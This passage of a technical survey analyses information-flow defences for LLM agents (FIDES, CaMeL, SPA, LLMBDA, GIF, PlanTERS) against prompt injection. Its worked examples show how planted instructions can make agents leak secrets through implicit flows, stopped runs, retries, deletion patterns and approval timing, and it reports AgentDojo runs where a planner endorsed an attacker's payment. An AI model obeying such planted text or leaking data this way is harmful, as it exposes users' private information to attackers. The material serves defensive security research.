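The leak depends on the planner choosing between arguments that were already in variables. If the planner wrote "1" or "0" to the stranger after opening the balance, FIDES would label that text secret, because the model wrote it in a secret conversation. Permitted flow alone would then block the message. FIDES is stricter here than CaMeL's NORMAL mode, which treats both digits as public. But Costa and colleagues used a permissive rule in their tests for tools that send messages. That rule allows a call that violates permitted flow if the decision was trusted, on the assumption that the user intended the release, so the digit would also be sent.

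### Data-independent and data-dependent tasks

Costa and colleagues define a task *t* by a request, a list of tools and a set *D* of possible contents of the user's accounts. Write ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) for the set of all sequences of tool calls, each ending in a final response, that solve the task when the accounts contain *d*. Queries to the model do not count. The task is data-independent if some sequence works for every *d* in *D*:

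⋂ ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *d* in *D*.

A task is data-dependent if the planner needs information about the data before it can choose the right calls. Sending the last three emails to a colleague on Slack is data-independent, since the agent can always read three emails and pass the variable on. The task with the meeting request is data-dependent, because the right calls depend on whether the mailbox contains a request.

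The gap is unavoidable only in data-dependent tasks. If the agent makes the same calls whatever the secrets are, *g* is the same function in every run. Explicit secrecy then implies that the observer sees the same thing in every run, which is noninterference, at least for everything the model includes. But the planner must choose that same sequence of calls every time. It might instead read a private note it does not need and make an extra search because of it. Even a data-dependent task reveals no secret if its calls depend only on public data.

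Costa and colleagues report that 5 per cent of office tasks in AgentDojo are data-dependent, compared with 10 per cent of travel tasks and over 40 per cent in both banking and Slack, where an agent handles account balances and private channels. These shares amount to 20 of the benchmark's 97 tasks.

Data hidden in variables can still influence the agent's tool calls. In one trace from Costa and colleagues, the user asks the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The planner cannot open variables. It sees a variable name in place of each message and an empty list for one channel, so it adds Alice to that channel. It chooses the channel from the number of variables, without reading any messages. Alice now knows which channel has the fewest messages, even compared with channels she cannot read. If there are four channels, she learns up to two bits.

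### Releasing small answers

FIDES can make an exception for answers that carry little information. It adds the answer's type to its label and orders the types by how much they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string.

A policy can then accept an untrusted Boolean value where it would refuse an untrusted string. Costa and colleagues mention two uses. Endorsement lets an untrusted answer influence an important action, as in the calendar example. Declassification lets an answer derived from secret data go to a public destination. The limit holds for a single answer, since a yes or no carries at most one bit.

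But the limit applies to each answer separately, so the total grows with the number of answers. Ten yes-or-no answers carry up to ten bits, and they carry all ten only if each answer is equally likely to be yes or no and independent of the others. Ten choices from a list of four carry up to twenty bits. An ordinary request can easily produce that many answers. If a user asks the agent to go through her last forty emails and reply only to those that concern her move, the agent may make forty yes-or-no decisions. Each sender can see one of them, and senders who share what they see can combine the answers.

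The types in labels cannot track how many bits have been released. The join of two labels contains the join of their types, and the join of bool with bool is bool. After the planner has opened ten Boolean answers, its conversation contains up to ten bits, but the type in its label is the same as after one. A policy that accepts this label once will therefore accept it every time. A workable limit would need a running total of the bits released, with a refusal or a request for approval once the total reaches a set maximum. FIDES could support this, since Costa and colleagues note that its policies can be extended to cover earlier calls.

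As with CaMeL, if the quarantined model reads the attacker's text together with private data, the attacker may also choose what the small answers encode. Garby and colleagues add that a reviewer looking at one run cannot tell an intended release from a leak, because both appear as a Boolean that the policy accepted.

The published results don't measure how much constrained decoding would leak in use. Costa and colleagues left it out of the planner they tested because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it. They also hid values based only on their integrity labels, so a trusted but secret value such as a bank balance would have entered the planner's conversation directly.

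### What AgentDojo measures

The evaluation pairs each user task with the attacks from the same environment. Costa and colleagues chose an attack in which the injected text names the tools the agent should use, and they treated as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark targets. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic planner running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. With FIDES but no checks, 21 succeeded, because the planner could still open an untrusted variable and continue. With checks, none succeeded against either planner.

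That zero comes from a manual review. AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues rejected cases in which AgentDojo counted a refused call as a success, the policy allowed the action because it leaked nothing, or the attacker only changed the agent's words, for example to make it recommend a hotel. Excluding the first group is clearly right, but whether to exclude the last depends on the goal, since a user who books the recommended hotel has still been misled.

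FIDES helps the planner complete more tasks under the same checks. The figures below are percentages of tasks completed without an attack, using o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI:

| Environment | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

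On average, FIDES gains about 16 percentage points over the basic planner with checks, and about 8 with GPT-4o. It does worse on travel. Many tools there may run on untrusted data as long as nothing private leaves, so the basic planner loses little to the checks. Many of the failures in banking are intended, because several tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the agent may not schedule a payment after reading an untrusted file.

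None of these figures measures implicit flows. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful if a function confirms that the agent carried out the attacker's goal, such as sending a payment or an email. An observer can draw conclusions from the agent's ordinary calls without any such action. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change her password if it finds a suspicious transaction. In a run that Costa and colleagues describe, the planner saw the amounts of recent transactions but not their descriptions, judged a large one suspicious and changed the password. AgentDojo recorded the task as completed, but anyone who had stolen the old password would notice that it no longer worked and learn something about the transactions.

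To detect this, a benchmark would have to run the same request on two accounts that differ only in their secrets and compare what an outsider sees. Because a model's choices are partly random, the benchmark would need many runs on each account to compare how often each call occurs.

### The reasons for stopping at explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues relax the guarantee because they consider noninterference too restrictive for useful agents. The invitation example supports them, since a defence that refused both acceptances would protect the balance but also block what the flat-hunter had asked for. They add that explicit secrecy is enough to stop most practical injection attacks, and that established systems rely on it, including web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracks private data through Android apps.

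FIDES also leaves some flows untracked because noninterference is a property of pairs of runs, and FIDES monitors only a single run. Costa and colleagues show that this kind of monitor can enforce explicit secrecy together with rules about which sequences of events are allowed.

These reasons justify allowing some implicit flows, but they do not show that the flows are small. A single choice between two calls reveals at most one bit, but FIDES does not limit how many choices a task contains or how many tasks are run. The comparison with phone apps is also imperfect, because a reviewer can search an app's code for branches that depend on private data, while an agent's branches arise from the request and the data, and a stranger can influence them by choosing what to offer.

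FIDES limits what the stranger can do. If the planner opens his email, its conversation becomes untrusted, and it may no longer take actions that require a trusted decision. He can then influence only the calls that nobody classified as important. The evaluation's policies cover tools that post a web page or download a file, but not tools that only read a page, even though web searches can be visible according to the threat model.

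As a compromise, FIDES could ask the user before a secret decision produces a call that an outsider can see, since it already records which decisions are secret. The user would then at least know that accepting Thursday's invitation reveals something. This would not cover cases where the agent decides not to make a call, because there would be nothing to check, and it would add to the approvals that users tend to click through.

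### Whether later systems close the gap

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES in May as a feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft, the feature is based on the FIDES paper, propagates labels through tool calls and enforces policies before a sensitive tool runs. That description gives no reason to expect the feature to provide more than explicit secrecy.

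Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, does not track implicit flows either. It keeps the same threat model and enforcement but improves the planning. The planner has access to the labels and policies, so it can avoid calls that FIDES would block. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data once, where FIDES would need her approval for each later call. For an email with ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9 per cent more tasks than FIDES without human help. One of its shortcuts may make implicit flows worse. Once the planner opens one variable without endorsement, it opens all of them, because hiding the rest no longer helps it avoid approvals. The next visible call can then depend on more of the user's mail.

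FlowSeal, the defence in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, addresses one implicit flow. In the attack, an acquaintance who wants to know a man's medical history gives his agent a shared page of true and invented records and asks it to delete the wrong ones. The agent writes nothing private, but the records it leaves are the true ones. With *n* records, this can reveal up to *n* bits. The attack exposed 75.6 per cent of the sensitive items against a defence written into the agent's prompt, and 2.3 per cent against FlowSeal. FlowSeal intercepts each outgoing change and has a separate language model compare it with the protected records. This model can recognise a revealing pattern of deletions, but the guarantee depends on its judgement. FlowSeal does not label the decisions behind a call, so it cannot track implicit flows in general.

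*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) does track these flows. Its planner, like CaMeL's, writes a complete plan before any tool runs, but in a language with only six types of step. A checker then gives every step inside a branch or loop the label of the condition or list that controls it. It examines both sides of each branch, so it also covers assignments that never run, which CaMeL's labels miss. The flat-hunter's plan for the two invitations would fail the check if the tool for accepting invitations may not receive secrets. The stranger would learn nothing about her balance from this refusal, because it comes before the agent has looked at the balance. SPA also does not let the planner try again after a failure, which removes the retry loop that CaMeL leaves unlabelled.

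SPA sets the permitted secrecy for each tool, not for each recipient. If a developer allows the email tool to handle secrets so that the flat-hunter can write to her accountant, that permission also covers emails to the stranger. A plan can still fail while it runs, for example when a tool returns data in the wrong form, and whether it fails may depend on a secret. Girrens and Wang define when a plan counts as safe but do not prove noninterference.

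With its label checks switched on, SPA completed 29.0 per cent of AgentDojo tasks, down from 53.0 per cent, while successful attacks fell from four to none in 949 runs. The typical refusal concerned untrusted data used as an argument for a tool that requires trusted input, so most of the loss has little to do with implicit flows. Girrens and Wang did not test the tracking of secret decisions separately, so their figures do not show how much of the loss it caused.

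## LLMBDA: what a proved interpreter stops and what it still lets through

SPA tracks the conditions behind a call, but Girrens and Wang did not prove that its plans keep secrets. In 2026, Garby and colleagues published LLMBDA, a small programming language for agents, and proved that its programs do keep secrets, with one exception. Their theorem holds for every program in the language, including those that a language model writes while the agent is running. The exception is that a secret may determine whether a run finishes. This can leak far less or far more than the one bit people often assume, depending on how often runs stop, what the observer sees before they stop and whether anyone starts them again.

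### Labels on values, conversations and control

LLMBDA extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language built from functions, with operations for talking to a language model. A program can send a message to the current conversation and receive the model's reply. If the reply is code, the program can run it. The program can also clear the conversation or fork it, which means working on a temporary copy and then discarding it.

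Every value has a label, and so do the conversation and the program counter, which marks the current point of control. In the simplest version, a label is a set that may contain U for untrusted and S for secret, so the four labels are {}, {U}, {S} and {U, S}. Information may flow from one label to another only if the second contains everything in the first. The conversation's label combines the labels of all messages sent to it, and each reply gets that label.

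LLMBDA needs no special rule for conditions because it encodes them as function calls. The test selects one of two functions, which the program then calls. A function's body runs under the function's label, so if the test reads a secret balance, everything computed in the chosen branch is secret too. Garby and colleagues note that if the rule for function calls didn't apply the function's label to its body, the interpreter would ignore control flow, as FIDES does.

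These operations are enough to build the dual-LLM pattern. To question a quarantined model about the stranger's email, a program forks the conversation, clears the copy and sends the question together with the email. Both the copy and the reply become untrusted. The program then discards the copy, so the planner's conversation contains neither the email nor its label. CaMeL and FIDES build this separation into their architecture, while in LLMBDA it is a short function that a developer can rewrite. The theorem also covers the rewritten version.

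### A message inside a secret branch

The conversation is a kind of variable, so a program can use it for the same trick that defeats CaMeL's labels. Garby and colleagues give an example, which looks roughly like this in Python:

```
ask("Remember that x is false.")
if secret:
    ask("Now make x true.")
answer = ask("What is x?")
```

If the secret is true, the second message makes the conversation secret, and the answer "true" is also secret. If the secret is false, the program never sends the second message. The conversation and the answer "false" stay public, although that answer reveals the secret.

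LLMBDA prevents this by applying the no-high-upgrade check to the conversation. A program can send a message only if the program counter's label may flow to the conversation's label. Inside the branch, the program counter has the label {S} but the conversation still has {}, so the interpreter stops with an error.

| Secret | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| True | The answer is "true", labelled secret | The run stops at the second message |
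| False | The answer is "false", labelled public | The answer is "false", labelled public |

This program still leaks with the check in place. If it forwards public answers to the stranger, he receives "false" in one case and nothing in the other. Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* that guarantees of this type usually leave out the bit that an observer learns from whether a program finished, even when the security check itself stopped it.

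A developer can close the leak by labelling the first message secret, even though it contains nothing private. The conversation then has the label {S} before the branch, both runs finish, and the answer is secret in both. But the program can no longer send the answer to the stranger, whatever the answer is.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem, termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference (TIPNI), concerns an observer who may read everything up to some label *m*, and two starting situations that differ only in what he may not read. Each situation gives a probability for each outcome the observer might see. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, because runs that get stuck or go on forever have no outcome. Under TIPNI, the two sets of probabilities are compatible, meaning that they could become equal if some of the unfinished runs finished in a suitable way.

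In symbols, let *C*₀ and *C*₁ be the two conversations at the start, and *e*₀ and *e*₁ the two programs with their data. Write ~ₘ for "looks the same to the observer" and ⟦*C*, *e*⟧ₘ for the probabilities of what he sees. Then

*C*₀ ~ₘ *C*₁ and *e*₀ ~ₘ *e*₁ ⟹ ⟦*C*₀, *e*₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦*C*₁, *e*₁⟧ₘ.

Two sets of probabilities μ and ν are compatible, written μ ⌣ ν, if there is a third set ω with

μ(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and ν(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) for every outcome *q*, and Σ ω(*q*) ≤ 1.

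Garby and colleagues first tried a simpler definition that compares only the runs that finish, but found it was wrong. For example, an agent picks Thursday or Friday for a viewing, each with probability 0.5, and whether the user is short of money is secret. If the user is short, every run that picked Thursday gets stuck. Friday then has probability 1 among the finished runs instead of 0.5, so the simpler definition would report a violation, even though the secret affected only whether a run finished. Under TIPNI the two cases are compatible, because ω can give each day 0.5.

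The definition comes from a general recipe in *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (Hunt, Sands and Stucki, 2022) for weakening an information-flow property so that it ignores leaks through termination. Garby and colleagues later found that Smith and Alpízar had proposed essentially the same property in 2011, for simpler programs that make random choices.

The proof constructs ω with a second, imaginary interpreter, which skips any computation as soon as its label rises above *m* and returns an empty value. Since it never reads the secrets, it produces the same probabilities for both starting situations. It also finishes at least as often as the real interpreter, because it skips the computations where a secret could make the real one get stuck. These two properties allow its probabilities to serve as ω. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a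 programming language and proof checker. They also wrote the real interpreter in Lean, so the theorem applies to the program that runs the agent.

The theorem holds whatever the model writes. Code in a model's reply runs under the label of the conversation that produced it. An attacker who completely controls a model through a planted email can make it return any program, but the interpreter will label every result of that program untrusted.

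### How much a stopped run can reveal

TIPNI also limits how different the observer's two views can be. Write div(μ) for the probability that a run does not finish. The statistical distance between the outcomes satisfies

Δ(μ, ν) = ½ Σ |μ(*q*) − ν(*q*)| ≤ ½ (div(μ) + div(ν)).

This follows from compatibility. The probabilities in ω exceed those in μ by at most div(μ) in total, and those in ν by at most div(ν). The total difference between μ and ν is therefore at most div(μ) + div(ν), and halving that sum gives the bound.

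If 10 per cent of runs fail to finish with one secret and 30 per cent with another, the distance is at most (0.10 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.20. The following probabilities reach that limit:

| What the stranger receives | Balance 1,100 | Balance 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance for Thursday | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Acceptance for Friday | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Nothing, because the run stopped | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The differences in the first two rows are 0.30 and 0.10, and half their sum is 0.20. The formula ignores the last row, from which a stranger who can tell that a run has stopped also learns something. Counting silence as another outcome raises the distance to 0.30. In general, the distance calculated this way can be as large as the larger of the two non-termination probabilities. If both balances were equally likely beforehand, the stranger would guess the right one 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50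 per cent without any message.

If every run finishes, the bound is zero and the observer's probabilities do not depend on the secret. But the theorem also allows a program that stops whenever the secret is true and finishes whenever it is false, like the example with *x*, and anyone who notices the stop learns the entire bit. A developer who wants to rely on the bound therefore has to measure how often an agent stops on each kind of task, because an agent that rarely stops on average may still stop on one task whenever the balance is low.

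### Several messages before the stop

TIPNI compares final results, but an agent may have sent several emails by the time it stops. *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, 2008) showed that a program that produces output as it runs can leak its whole secret in a single run. The paper's example program counts upwards, printing each number, and enters an endless loop when it reaches the secret, so the last number printed is the secret. Three established information-flow checkers accepted this program as secure, because the branch on the secret prints nothing and changes no variable. Replacing the endless loop with an uncaught error has the same effect.

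An agent could do the same by email. It sends the stranger the number 1, then gets stuck if the balance is below 1,000 pounds. Otherwise it sends 2, gets stuck if the balance is below 2,000 pounds, and so on. Every message is a public constant sent while the program counter is public, but the stranger can work out the balance to within a thousand pounds from the last number.

The leak is slow, however. Askarov and colleagues prove that if a deterministic program satisfies their version of the guarantee, then for a given public input the secret can affect only where the sequence of outputs breaks off. With *n* outputs there are *n* + 1 places to stop, so the observer learns at most

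log₂(*n* + 1) bits.

Three emails can reveal two bits, but singling out one of a million balances can take 999,999. The search through CaMeL's retry loop needs only twenty attempts, because the attacker can ask a new question each time. For leaks like the email one, Askarov and colleagues conclude that an attacker can do no better than try the possible secrets one after another. That is reassuring for a long random password but much less so for a secret with few possible values, such as whether the user is getting divorced.

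LLMBDA's theorem does not cover this case because its tools have no effects outside the program. Each tool takes a description of the world, such as the mailbox and the bank account, and returns a changed description. Garby and colleagues defend this model by arguing that the agent cannot distinguish it from real side effects. But the stranger can, because a real email tool delivers each message immediately, and stopping the run later does not recall it. A developer could meet the theorem's conditions by holding all outgoing messages until the run finishes, but the agent could then never wait for a reply before taking its next step.

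### Retries inside and outside the language

A loop written in LLMBDA is part of the tracked program, unlike CaMeL's retry loop. An error message has a label like any other value, and a program based on a secret error message is also secret. A policy violation ends the whole run, including the loop, and the program cannot catch it as an error. The program therefore cannot use one refusal to choose its next query.

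This makes retries on real data nearly useless, since one untrusted or secret error affects everything that follows. Garby and colleagues therefore gave their agent, Randori, a practice phase. The planner writes a program and runs it on an artificial bank account, where payments change nothing and every file contains the same placeholder text, so errors can't reveal real data. If the program fails, the planner corrects it and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. It then writes a final version, which runs once on the real account.

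Randori doesn't check labels during practice, so a policy violation first appears in the real run, where it can't be repaired. Garby and colleagues suggest simulating the label checks during practice, which would catch some of these violations earlier.

None of this helps if someone outside the language starts the agent again. A user who sees an error will probably repeat her request, and an assistant that handles incoming mail may start a new run for every message. Each run begins with clean labels. Birgisson and Sabelfeld (2011), in *Multi-run security*, studied programs that are secure for a single run by this standard but that an attacker can run repeatedly with new inputs. One of their programs loops forever if the bit of the secret that the attacker selects is 1. Jif, a Java-based tool, had certified a program with such a leak, and in their test they extracted about one bit per second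 from it, enough to recover a credit card number in less than a minute.

Repetition is dangerous in their examples because the attacker can change the question. If a deterministic program's stopping depends only on the secret, it gives the same answer every time, so repeating it reveals nothing new. Agents lack this protection because their behaviour is partly random. If a run stops with probability 0.10 for one balance and 0.30 for another, a hundred repetitions produce around ten stops in the first case and thirty in the second, which is almost always enough to tell the two balances apart.

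Birgisson and Sabelfeld propose rejecting programs in which attacker-controlled and secret data together affect whether the program finishes. The remaining leak is then at most one bit over any number of runs, apart from what the developer has chosen to release. LLMBDA's labels contain the information needed for this check, since a condition that depends on both kinds of data has the label {U, S}. But the check would have to happen before the run, because stopping a program halfway would cause the leak that the check is meant to prevent. It could also reject requests that people want to make, such as comparing the balance with the deposit named in an email.

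### Endorsement

Integrity labels can also block legitimate tasks, since an agent that makes payments only on trusted data cannot pay a bill whose details are in an untrusted file. For such cases, LLMBDA has an explicit operation, `endorse`, which marks an untrusted value as trusted. In one example, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few categories, and the agent uses the category as the subject of its reply. The attacker can then only choose among those categories. FIDES accepts small answers like this as part of a policy, whereas in LLMBDA the exception is written in the program, where a reviewer can find it.

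Endorsing a value labelled {U, S} removes the U but keeps the S, so the value remains secret. Garby and colleagues proved that their guarantee for secrets holds whatever an attacker writes in the untrusted inputs and whatever the program endorses. Endorsement also has no effect inside code that runs under an untrusted label, so a planted program cannot mark its own results as trusted. This protection fails if an earlier endorsement removed the U from the text that led to the program. To prevent this, Garby and colleagues suggest giving endorsed values an extra tag and refusing to endorse them a second time.

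Telling the stranger whether the user can pay requires the opposite exception, declassification. Garby and colleagues explain that the same construction supports declassification if the two halves of the label are swapped, but the theorem then protects integrity instead of secrecy. When a user wants the agent to give an answer, LLMBDA can show where the program releases the information, but not whether the release is harmless.

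### The banking test

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks. There are 16 tasks and 9 attacks, which makes 144 combinations. They ran each combination three times with each of three models, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs, and also ran each task three times without an attack. For comparison, they reran CaMeL with two of the models, with and without its policy checks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack:

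| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0 | 75.0 | 64.6 |
| Randori without endorsement | not tested | 62.5 | 54.2 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7 | not tested | 70.8 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5 | not tested | 37.5 |

Randori always has its checks on, yet it completes about as many tasks as CaMeL does with its checks off. There were only 16 different tasks, so the 95 per cent confidence intervals extend roughly 19 to 27 percentage points in each direction, and small differences could be due to chance. In attacked runs, Randori completed 59 to 65 per cent of tasks, compared with 71 to 72 per cent for CaMeL without checks.

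The large gap between Randori and CaMeL with checks comes partly from looser enforcement, not only from a better interpreter. Randori's tools enforce only some of CaMeL's policies, and less strictly. Its planner can also endorse data where CaMeL would refuse the call, and the results without endorsement show that this matters. Garby and colleagues also cite TypeGuard, a similar defence written in Haskell, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them. Its designers observed that many tasks require flows that no secure policy would allow. Some of the loss therefore comes from the tasks themselves, and endorsement avoids it by making an exception.

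Two of the 1,296 attacks succeeded, both with GPT-5.2 and on the same combination of user task and attack. The user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, but the attacker has replaced the file's contents with his own payment request. The planner endorsed the payment details, and the money went to the attacker. Without endorsement, LLMBDA blocks both this attack and the legitimate payment, because its labels record where a payment request came from, not whether it is fraudulent.

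The attack success rate of 0.15 per cent overstates how much the labels contribute. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack requires a tool call or file that an ordinary plan for the task would never include, so planning before reading is usually enough to defeat it. Two successes in the 423 runs of the other 47 combinations give a rate of about 0.5 per cent. The test also provides little evidence about whether secrets are protected, because no tool in the published list of Randori's banking tools restricts who may read the data it returns, and nobody tried to infer a balance from runs that stopped.

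### What the proof takes for granted

The proof establishes that labels spread correctly, but a developer still has to attach the right labels to the data and put checks in the tools. For example, in the list of banking tools, only the file reader marks its results as untrusted. The list gives no such mark for recent transactions, although the sender of a payment can write its description. If a program treats that description as trusted, an attacker's text in it will pass every check even though the theorem holds.

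The theorem does not cover timing. An outcome consists of the final conversation and the final value, so two runs can count as identical even if one takes a minute longer. This can easily happen because a branch on a secret is allowed to call the model again if the conversation is already secret. Anyone who can time the run may notice the extra call.

The guarantee also does not cover leaks to the company that operates the model. When a program sends a secret message to the conversation, the interpreter raises the conversation's label, but it does not check whether the company may read the message. A developer would have to add that check or run the model locally.

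### Measuring how much passes through a model

LLMBDA gives a reply the label of the entire conversation, even if a secret passage had almost no influence on it. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure the influence instead. A model represents each token of its prompt as a list of numbers. GIF shifts the numbers for one passage slightly and calculates how much the probabilities of the next token change. If the passage can push the output in several independent directions with strengths *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, the flow is

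½ Σ log₂(1 + τ *a*ᵢ²) bits,

where τ determines the size of the shifts. A direction with τ *a*ᵢ² = 3 contributes one bit, a direction with τ *a*ᵢ² = 15 contributes two, and a direction that does not affect the output contributes nothing.

In one example, an agent screens job applicants, and it obeys an instruction planted in a CV to recommend the applicant at a $200,000 salary. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the planted instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the text. A policy could block the recommendation because the applicant's text influenced it more than the employer's did. Plain labels would mark every recommendation based on a CV as untrusted, even when the CV contains no planted instruction.

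Štorek and colleagues report that GIF found nearly all harmful flows on three agent benchmarks, including AgentDojo. When GIF selected passages for a small model to judge, the two together were at least as accurate as the much larger GPT-5.5, at less than an eightieth of the cost. GIF needs access to a model's internals, which commercial providers seldom offer, but it also found the important flows in a larger model by taking measurements on one up to 200 times smaller.

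GIF also has a proof in Lean, but it covers less than LLMBDA's. It shows that the measure does not underestimate the flow for very small shifts around one prompt, provided that the model behaves smoothly there. Changing a balance from 900 to 1,100 pounds replaces one text with another, which may not be a small shift. GIF also measures influence on the model in bits, rather than how much an outsider learns. A balance may strongly affect whether the agent writes "1" or "0", but an outsider who reads that digit receives at most one bit.

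## PlanTERS: how the verdict depends on what the attacker sees

LLMBDA's theorem covers an observer who reads the results of finished runs but cannot time them. The stranger who writes to the flat-hunter's assistant may also notice when an email arrives, receive an error message, or own the server of a page that the assistant opens. PlanTERS (Plan-Then-Execute Relative Security), the framework in which Dongol proved that Tagged Branch leaks, takes the observer as a parameter. Several of the 25 small agents he judged with it are secure against one observer but leak to another.

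### A reference agent that ignores planted text

Suppose the flat-hunter lets her assistant tell anyone who requests a meeting when she is free. Noninterference forbids this. A declassification policy would permit it by listing what the agent may release, but somebody has to write that policy for each task. Dongol considers it too crude to call an agent insecure whenever its model obeys planted text. If the stranger writes "send me her calendar" and the model obeys, he learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have told him.

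PlanTERS therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same checks but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent.

A leak involves two runs. Let *S*(*r*) be the secrets in a run *r*, *A*(*r*) the attacker's inputs and *O*(*r*) his observations. Two runs *r*₁ and *r*₂ leak the pair of secrets (*s*₁, *s*₂) if

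*S*(*r*₁) = *s*₁, *S*(*r*₂) = *s*₂, *A*(*r*₁) = *A*(*r*₂) and *O*(*r*₁) ≠ *O*(*r*₂).

Derrick, Dongol and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relative Security* that the inputs have to match because the attacker's own behaviour could otherwise cause a difference in what he sees. Relative security requires that, for every pair leaked by two runs of the attacked agent, two runs of the reference agent leak the same pair. Each reference run must start with the same stored data and trusted inputs as its counterpart, but the attacker may send the reference agent a different email.

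The calendar assistant passes because of this freedom. For any two different calendars, the planted instruction leads to two different messages, and so does an honest request to the reference agent. If the planted text also asks for a password reset code that the assistant has stored, the assistant fails, because no email makes the reference agent send the code. Each verdict applies to one particular planted instruction, and Dongol states separately which of his verdicts hold for every attack.

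The idea comes from processor security, where *Relative security* (Dongol, Griffin and Popescu, 2024) proposed it for attacks such as Spectre. The reference there is the same program run without speculation. Derrick and colleagues discuss a function that takes a number *x* from the attacker and loads the first element of an array if *x* is below a limit *N*. The load leaves a readable trace in the processor's cache. With *N* = 2, a call with *x* = 3 can load the element if the processor mispredicts the branch, but an ordinary call with *x* = 1 loads it too, so speculation adds no leak. With *N* = 0, the element can be loaded only after a misprediction, so the function is insecure.

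### What the attacker controls

In a PlanTERS agent, a trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. A runtime monitor, which is ordinary trusted software, allows or refuses each tool call and each read of untrusted content. Agents like FIDES are out of scope because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to run.

Each verdict depends on three axes: what the attacker observes, how he controls the model, and what an obeyed instruction can do.

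On the second axis, Dongol makes the worst-case assumption. The attacker chooses which texts the model treats as instructions and when it follows them, and the arguments of an injected call may depend on everything in the agent's memory, including the secrets. Defences that rely on the model behaving as intended fail under this assumption. Spotlighting, for example, marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it and ignore instructions in it. In PlanTERS the attacker can choose a model that follows those instructions however the developer marks the text, so the agent still leaks. This doesn't show how often a real model would follow them.

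The one restriction is that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so when it obeys cannot depend on a secret or on whether the monitor refused an earlier call.

On the third axis, an obeyed instruction can be a single call inserted between two steps of the plan. In a dual-LLM agent, it can only corrupt an answer from the quarantined model. The most powerful kind of instruction is a whole program. Suppose the plan reads a private note and a stranger's email, then sends the email back to him as a quotation. An injected program can overwrite the variable that holds the email with the private note. The program makes no calls, but the plan's next call sends the stranger the note. Running injected programs in a sandbox that discards their changes when they end prevents this.

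### Three observers

Dongol checked his verdicts in Isabelle/HOL, in about 31,600 lines that he produced with the help of Anthropic's Claude Code. A proof checker can rule out mistakes in the proofs, but not a definition that compares the wrong runs. In PlanTERS, each observer comes with its own rule about which runs to compare:

| Observer | What it sees | Runs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Event-level | The contents and order of the calls visible to it | Runs with the same number of visible calls between one untrusted read and the next |
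| Step-level | Also the step at which each call happens | Runs with the same number of steps that read untrusted text at the same steps |
| With views | Also refused calls, or which source the agent reads | As for the step-level observer |

Dongol shows that a verdict of "secure" at the step level is not stronger than one at the event level, even though the step-level observer sees more. This is because PlanTERS compares only runs of equal length at the step level (last column). Suppose planted text makes the agent send the stranger "1" if the flat-hunter has at least 1,000 pounds and "0" otherwise, and the plan takes one extra internal step in the first case. At the event level, the two runs contain one message each, with different contents, which is a leak. At the step level, the runs have different lengths, so PlanTERS never compares them and counts the agent as secure, even though the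 step-level observer can read the same digit.

The event-level rule also misses leaks through the number of messages. If the stranger receives two messages when the user is short of money and one when she isn't, he can tell which is the case by counting them. PlanTERS does not compare those runs at the event level because their message counts differ.

Dongol proves that the two levels agree if the pattern of reads and visible calls depends only on the attacker's inputs. If the pattern depends on a secret, a "secure" verdict may only mean that the definition left out the comparison that would have revealed a leak. He says that channels through the number of messages, or through whether a run finishes, generally need another observation model. PlanTERS is therefore of limited use for the leaks that CaMeL's retry loop and LLMBDA's stopped runs allow.

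### Call Approval: a reply that arrives early

The flat-hunter is negotiating her rent by email. In each round, her assistant reads the stranger's message, waits for her to approve a reply, and sends it. Her notes contain the highest rent she would pay, but the plan never sends them.

If she approves only the use of the email tool, the model can follow a planted instruction after she approves her reply but before the plan sends it. The injected call emails her highest rent to the stranger and uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks her own reply.

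In the case that Dongol names Call Approval, she approves the exact message instead. Say she approves an offer of 1,100 pounds, and the planted text again asks for her highest rent:

| Step | Her limit is 1,250 | Her limit is 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Injected call: send her limit | Refused, because "1,250" is not the approved text | Allowed: the stranger receives "1,100" |
| The plan's call: send the offer | Allowed: the stranger receives "1,100" | Refused, because the approval is used up |

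Either way, the stranger receives one message that says "1,100", so the event-level observer learns nothing. Dongol proves this for every attack that consists of email calls, provided that the model eventually stops following the attacker's instructions. Under that condition, every approved reply eventually goes out, and nothing else does. But the step-level observer sees the offer come one step earlier in the second case and can conclude that the flat-hunter will not go any higher.

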